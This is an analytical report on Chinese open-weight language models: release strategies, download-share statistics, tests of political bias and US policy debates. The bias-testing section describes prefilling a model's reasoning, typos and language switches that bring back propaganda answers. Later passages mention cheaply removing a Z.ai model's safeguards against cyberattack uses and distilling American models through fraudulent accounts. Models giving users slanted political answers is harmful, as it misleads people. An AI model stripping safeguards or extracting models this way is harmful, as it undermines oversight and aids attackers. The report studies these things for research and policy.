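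ChinaTalk correctly identified the pressure on the companies but not how they would respond. It assumed a lab had to choose between publishing a model and charging for it, but by August the labs were doing some of both. They were the only sellers of access to a model for ten days or two weeks before publishing it, although part of that delay may have been for technical preparation. Moonshot and Alibaba then put conditions on the largest companies hosting their models, and Alibaba kept the best features for its own cloud.

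The release record looks more like companies deciding model by model what will make money than like companies following a standing order to publish. Z.ai has state investors and still chose to close a model. ByteDance, whose Doubao app had more than 100 million daily users by the end of 2025, keeps its Doubao models closed. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, publicly called open source "a kind of IQ tax", meaning that people who choose it haven't worked out the real costs. Baidu later published its Ernie 4.5 models but kept Ernie 5.0 closed. None of these companies suffered a visible penalty. The holdouts don't rule out a state strategy, since Beijing wouldn't need every company to take part, but they make it unlikely that publishing was compulsory.

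Alibaba's change of mind is harder to explain. 腾讯科技 points out that since 2024 Alibaba had published good models while selling its larger "Max" models only through its API. It had never published a Max model before Qwen3.8, so the release was not simply a return to openness after the closed spring. Alibaba also has a large cloud business, so it had less need than Moonshot for others to host its models.

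Competition is the most likely reason Alibaba promised to release Qwen3.8's weights. Once K3 was available, a closed Qwen of similar quality would have had trouble attracting developers. But political encouragement may also have played a part. K3 appeared on 16 July, Xi praised open source in a speech on 17 July, and Alibaba had previewed Qwen3.8 by 20 July. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) celebrated both Alibaba and K3's developer before the end of the month, when Alibaba had only promised its weights. In the spring, ChinaTalk had wondered whether companies would feel obliged not to undermine the Party's enthusiasm for open source. Officials had also sent the opposite signal, having recently met Alibaba to discuss limits on advanced models. No public evidence shows which of these influenced Alibaba's decision.

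## Use abroad, political content and the American response

Claims about Chinese influence abroad usually start with download counts from Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found from the site's download logs that China had narrowly overtaken the United States. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads of new models and American developers for 15.8 percent. More than half of all downloads of new models went to those from unaffiliated individuals and international online groups, many of whom repackage other people's work. If a hobbyist compresses a Qwen model to fit on a laptop, downloads of that version are counted under the hobbyist, not Alibaba.

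### Why the published shares differ

Later figures are much higher. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 leading language models, and Hugging Face (2026) published a figure in its spring review. OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, records how much text each model processes, and The Decoder's *Chinese AI Models Regularly Pass 30 Percent on OpenRouter* gives CNBC's figures for American companies there. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examines which models researchers choose for their papers.

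| Source | What it counts | Period | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Downloads of models of all types, less than a year old | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% |
| Hugging Face | Downloads on its site | Year to March 2026 | 41% |
| Lambert and Brand | Downloads of leading language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% |
| Lambert and Brand | OpenRouter tokens, leading open models only | January 2026 | 72.7% |
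| The Decoder | OpenRouter tokens, US companies | February to July 2026 | Over 30%, peak 46% |
| *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* | Open-weight choices in papers using one model family | Published August 2026 | 60.5% |

Much of the difference between these shares comes from the totals they are measured against. Lambert and Brand exclude hobbyists, so their total of 2.04 billion downloads covers only developers in China, the United States and Europe. Their OpenRouter figure excludes closed models, which accounted for about 70 percent of the site's traffic in 2025. Chinese open models averaged only 13 percent of all weekly traffic in the same OpenRouter study, which ARY News covers in *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*.

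Download shares also depend on how downloads are counted. Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user per day, while Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, including requests from automated software tests. Such tests mostly use small models, and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand track. This probably explains why DeepSeek had twice Qwen's share in Longpre and colleagues' count but is far behind Qwen in Lambert and Brand's. The Chinese lead is less clear among large models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super did exceptionally well compared with other models of similar size, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 did poorly.

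Neither method measures how many people use a model. A bank can serve a million customers with a model it downloaded once, and an automated test can download the same model every night without any users. Some of the use is also in China. Hugging Face notes that people typically use models from their own region most.

Derivative models show more commitment than downloads, because someone did further work on them. In early 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, 27,000 of Llama and 6,000 of DeepSeek. Qwen's total had reached 151,448 by August. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba claims twice as many derivatives, and 3 billion downloads in six months. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* reports that Hugging Face had recorded 2.045 billion downloads for the year. Hugging Face's count excludes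 ModelScope, Alibaba's own distribution site. Qwen ranks first on either set of numbers, but many derivatives probably have hardly any users, since about half of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads.

OpenRouter's data comes closer to measuring use, but its customers are unusual. Longpre and colleagues decided against using the data because it leans towards models that lack an API elsewhere. A company that buys GPT directly from OpenAI doesn't appear in it. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* cites an even higher estimate from Bloomberg. Even if the 60 percent figure is correct, it describes one marketplace, not American business as a whole.

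### Singapore and the soft-power claim

The best-known case of a public institution choosing a Chinese model is in Singapore. AI Singapore, the national AI programme, develops a family of models called SEA-LION for Southeast Asian languages. It built earlier versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 it released one built on Alibaba's Qwen3. Language was clearly a consideration, since Singapore's digital minister had said that Western models trained mainly on English might not meet the region's needs.

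Singapore's use of an Alibaba model as a base for SEA-LION shows that Alibaba made something a foreign government programme wanted. It is not evidence of soft power, which would require Singapore to become more inclined to want what China wants. The same generation of SEA-LION also came in a version built on Google's Gemma.

Three other start-ups give similarly practical reasons for their choice of model, and none mentions admiration for China. The head of a Nigerian start-up that uses DeepSeek praised its low cost and flexibility and the control it gives over local data. Lindy, an American start-up, moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek and says it saves millions. In Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026), another founder says a cheaper model isn't worth weeks of fixing its mistakes.

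A product also can't improve China's image among people who don't know it is Chinese, and few of the people who talk to Airbnb's customer service agent can know that it uses Qwen. If open models do bring China soft power, they probably do so mainly among developers and officials, who know what they are using. Better evidence would be a change in opinion or policy after a country adopted the models, but none of the adoption data measure either.

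### Tests of political content

Hiding a model's origin is less of an obstacle to the other kind of influence Ng described, in which the model's answers carry Chinese values. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested for this at the China Media Project, which researches Chinese media, with funding from the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency. They asked models from ten companies, including non-Chinese companies that had adapted Chinese weights, about subjects such as Xinjiang, Taiwan and China's reputation.

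Where they could, they ran the weights themselves or through an independent host, because Chinese companies add another filter on their own websites. They opened a fresh chat for each question, and asked it three times if the first answer left reasonable doubt. They called an answer "hard propaganda" if it repeated official slogans and rejected any other view, and "soft propaganda" if it looked ordinary but played down criticism or left it out. No company's models were completely free of both.

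The results varied a good deal:

- **Qwen:** The older Qwen2.5 discussed the Tiananmen massacre but followed the Party line on religious freedom and on human rights in Tibet. Qwen3 refused questions that Qwen2.5 had answered. It defended the government's actions in Xinjiang aggressively in English, yet cited criticism from Amnesty International in Thai and Hindi.
- **Kimi K2:** The downloadable version of Kimi-K2-Thinking gave official-sounding answers on Xinjiang and Taiwan. On Moonshot's international website, where the model could search the web, some answers were balanced and others stopped partway. When asked for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, the website version repeatedly put first a study tour run partly by a university that has worked with the Xinjiang authorities on publicity.
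- **NurAI:** A Malaysian company adapted DeepSeek V3 to make this chatbot for Muslim users. In English, it answered a question about Taiwan "as its own country" evenly, but typing "it's" for "its" brought back the claim that Taiwan has always belonged to China. Asked in Malay or Indonesian about China's international reputation, it gave only positives.

The study is useful for finding examples, but it was small and qualitative, so it can't show how common they are. It also did not put the same political questions to a set of American models for comparison. One of its techniques is especially weak as evidence of intent. The testers inserted the start of a model's private reasoning, including a statement that it had to remember its "fine-tuning knowledge about what to say about China", and let the model continue. The model produced a list of rules, but the prompt could have led it to invent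 them.

In September 2025, the American standards institute NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. NIST was not a neutral party, because the US government had asked for such tests in its AI Action Plan two months earlier, but its result supports the China Media Project's basic finding.

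### How the bias travels, and where it comes from

After a model has learned from large amounts of text, its developer trains it further on preferred answers. The resulting preferences are stored in the weights, so every copy has them, whereas a filter on the developer's website applies only there. Much of the bias seems to come from this later training. Colville and colleagues found almost none in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that skipped the usual training on example answers, and some of the highest levels in R1-0528, a finished product.

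Adapting an open-weight model changes only some of its answers. Abeja, a Japanese company with government grants, used Qwen2.5 as the base for a Japanese model. When the testers asked about Xinjiang, the model once replied that Alibaba Cloud had developed it and that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's position. The testers also tried a Singaporean government-backed model based on Qwen3, probably a version of SEA-LION, and got propaganda in some languages but not in others.

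Retraining can reduce the bias, but none of the retrained models in the study lost it entirely. Some went back to official answers after a typing error, and other researchers have seen censorship return after compressing a "de-censored" model. Developers who check only the most famous forbidden topics, such as Tiananmen, will miss most of this. The bias matters much less in a model that writes code than in one that answers questions about history.

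Chinese law could produce all of this without any plan to influence foreigners. Rules from 2023 require AI services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values", and the internet regulator checks models before their public release. The rules don't apply to services offered only abroad, so a company could legally make a separate foreign version, but publishing the version it already has is less work.

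Several test results fit this explanation better than they fit a propaganda campaign. When the testers asked Kimi in English about organising cross-border protests, without naming a country, it answered as if they were in China and cited Chinese law. Kimi's answers were also more balanced on its international website than from the bare weights, whereas a campaign aimed at foreigners would presumably start with the website. Qwen3's answers were particularly strict in English, which is evidence for a campaign, but that could also be because its developers concentrated compliance training on the languages they test most.

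NurAI has the closest links to the Chinese state. DeepSeek staff helped build it, and its maker runs an AI centre with a company owned by the Guangxi provincial government. China's regional officials were clearly using a DeepSeek model for diplomacy there, one that had been published months before the centre opened.

### What users depend on

Agathe Demarais's warning that Chinese models could become hard to displace has support in Congress. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, compares these models to Huawei equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment.

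The comparison is only partly right, because a company that runs downloaded weights depends on the Chinese developer only for updates and help, while one that uses the developer's API also risks price rises and losing the service.

Switching is easiest for companies that use models through an API. They redirect their requests to another model, rewrite some instructions and test the results. Lindy switched its whole business from Claude to DeepSeek this way, and could presumably switch again. A company that has adapted a model's weights must repeat the extra training on the new model, though it can reuse its own data. The House committees say that replacing a model can take months of work and that companies may not know which of their products contain a Chinese one.

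Meta's experience suggests that a lead in open models doesn't last by itself. Its Llama models' share of new derivatives fell from 44 percent in August 2024 to 11 percent in February 2026. Over the year to January 2026, Meta's share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter fell from 37.4 percent to zero, although this measure counts only the ten most-used open models each month. European models' share of new derivatives fell from 58 percent in early 2024 to 4 percent two years later. Qwen gained users because developers switch models readily, and it could lose them for the same reason.

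Still, model families do retain some of their users. Llama and Gemma each kept about a tenth of new derivatives despite few new releases, and Qwen has held at least 40 percent since May 2025. This looks more like a strong market position, which Alibaba has to maintain with good models, than a standard nobody can leave. Zhang and Xu's idea that governance norms come with the models has even less support, because someone who downloads a model accepts only a licence.

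### The American debate

OpenAI was early to describe the releases as a state project. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, it called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", compared it to Huawei, and proposed that the United States and its closest allies ban Chinese models that threaten privacy or security. OpenAI was complaining about a competitor, and the evidence on DeepSeek's funding contradicts "state-subsidized". "State-controlled" is fair only if it means that Beijing could force DeepSeek to cooperate. Whatever the reason for publishing R1, that power justifies caution about DeepSeek's app, which sends users' data to China. It is a weaker argument against downloaded weights, which send no data back by themselves.

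The AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed competing instead. It said open models had "geostrategic value" and promised to support American ones, while leaving the decision to publish to developers. The case for this policy doesn't depend on Beijing's motives. If widely used models bring influence, Washington has a reason to want American ones in use even if Alibaba releases its models only to sell cloud services. In September 2026 Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of models from "foreign adversary" countries. People's Daily Online's *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), a Global Times commentary, replied that the bill revealed American anxiety and turned technology into a geopolitical battleground. The bill's support for American models is easy to defend against that charge,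 since American developers also want cheap models they can run themselves.

The complaint about distillation concerns how Chinese companies make their models. According to America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges to at least three large Chinese developers, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the Senate in April 2026 that there was strong evidence of the practice, in testimony adapted from an earlier House hearing (Toner, 2026). In a memo the same month, the White House accused China-linked groups of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as Ticong (2026) reported in *White House Says China-Linked Actors Tried to 'Steal American AI'*.

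In the best reply, *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, Chan (2026) accepts that distillation is an important problem but argues that Kimi K3 came too close to the best American models for distillation alone to explain its performance. Distillation also doesn't explain why a company would release its model openly, because the company could copy a rival's abilities and still keep the resulting model closed.

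The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April, according to the House Select Committee on China. But *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had put no company on its trade blacklist over distillation. Anthropic had meanwhile made it harder for customers to extract its models' reasoning. Blocking fraudulent accounts and penalising the companies behind them require proof of what those companies did. Beijing's motive matters only if Washington wants to hold the Chinese government responsible.

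In November 2026, the two House committees made the broadest claim about motive, calling open-weight distribution "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". They cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". These statements are more direct evidence of foreign aims than general praise for open source. But the State Council's wording appears to come from the "AI+" plan of August 2025, so it can't explain earlier releases. The committees also say state investors and subsidised computing keep loss-making developers in business, but private investors have put large sums into the same companies.

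Most of what the committees recommend would make sense even if they were wrong about the strategy. They want an American alternative, better knowledge of which models are in use, stronger cyber defences and penalties for illicit distillation. The security argument in particular does not depend on motive, because a dangerous model can do the same damage even if its developer released it purely to attract customers. In September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Z.ai model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. The report makes the summer's reassuring assessments of Chinese models' offensive skills out of date.

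Washington had not imposed a general ban by October, and Zhou describes bans on government purchases as one of the narrower measures it was using. A purchasing ban can be justified by the models' behaviour and Beijing's power over their developers. A general ban would need a stronger justification, because it would also cover a company that runs tested weights offline for a harmless purpose. The claim that Beijing is deliberately making users dependent on Chinese models could provide one, but only if users found it hard to switch to other models.

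The Trump administration has also considered making companies such as Airbnb say on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report from November. Officials hoped to discourage the use of these models without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support. Colville and colleagues want the European Union to require disclosure of the base model whatever its country of origin. The case for this rule depends only on the models' effects, since users have reason to know what shaped the answers they get. A rule that singles out Chinese models also needs evidence that they are riskier than others for the job in question, and this is easier to show for a chatbot that discusses Taiwan than for one that changes holiday bookings.
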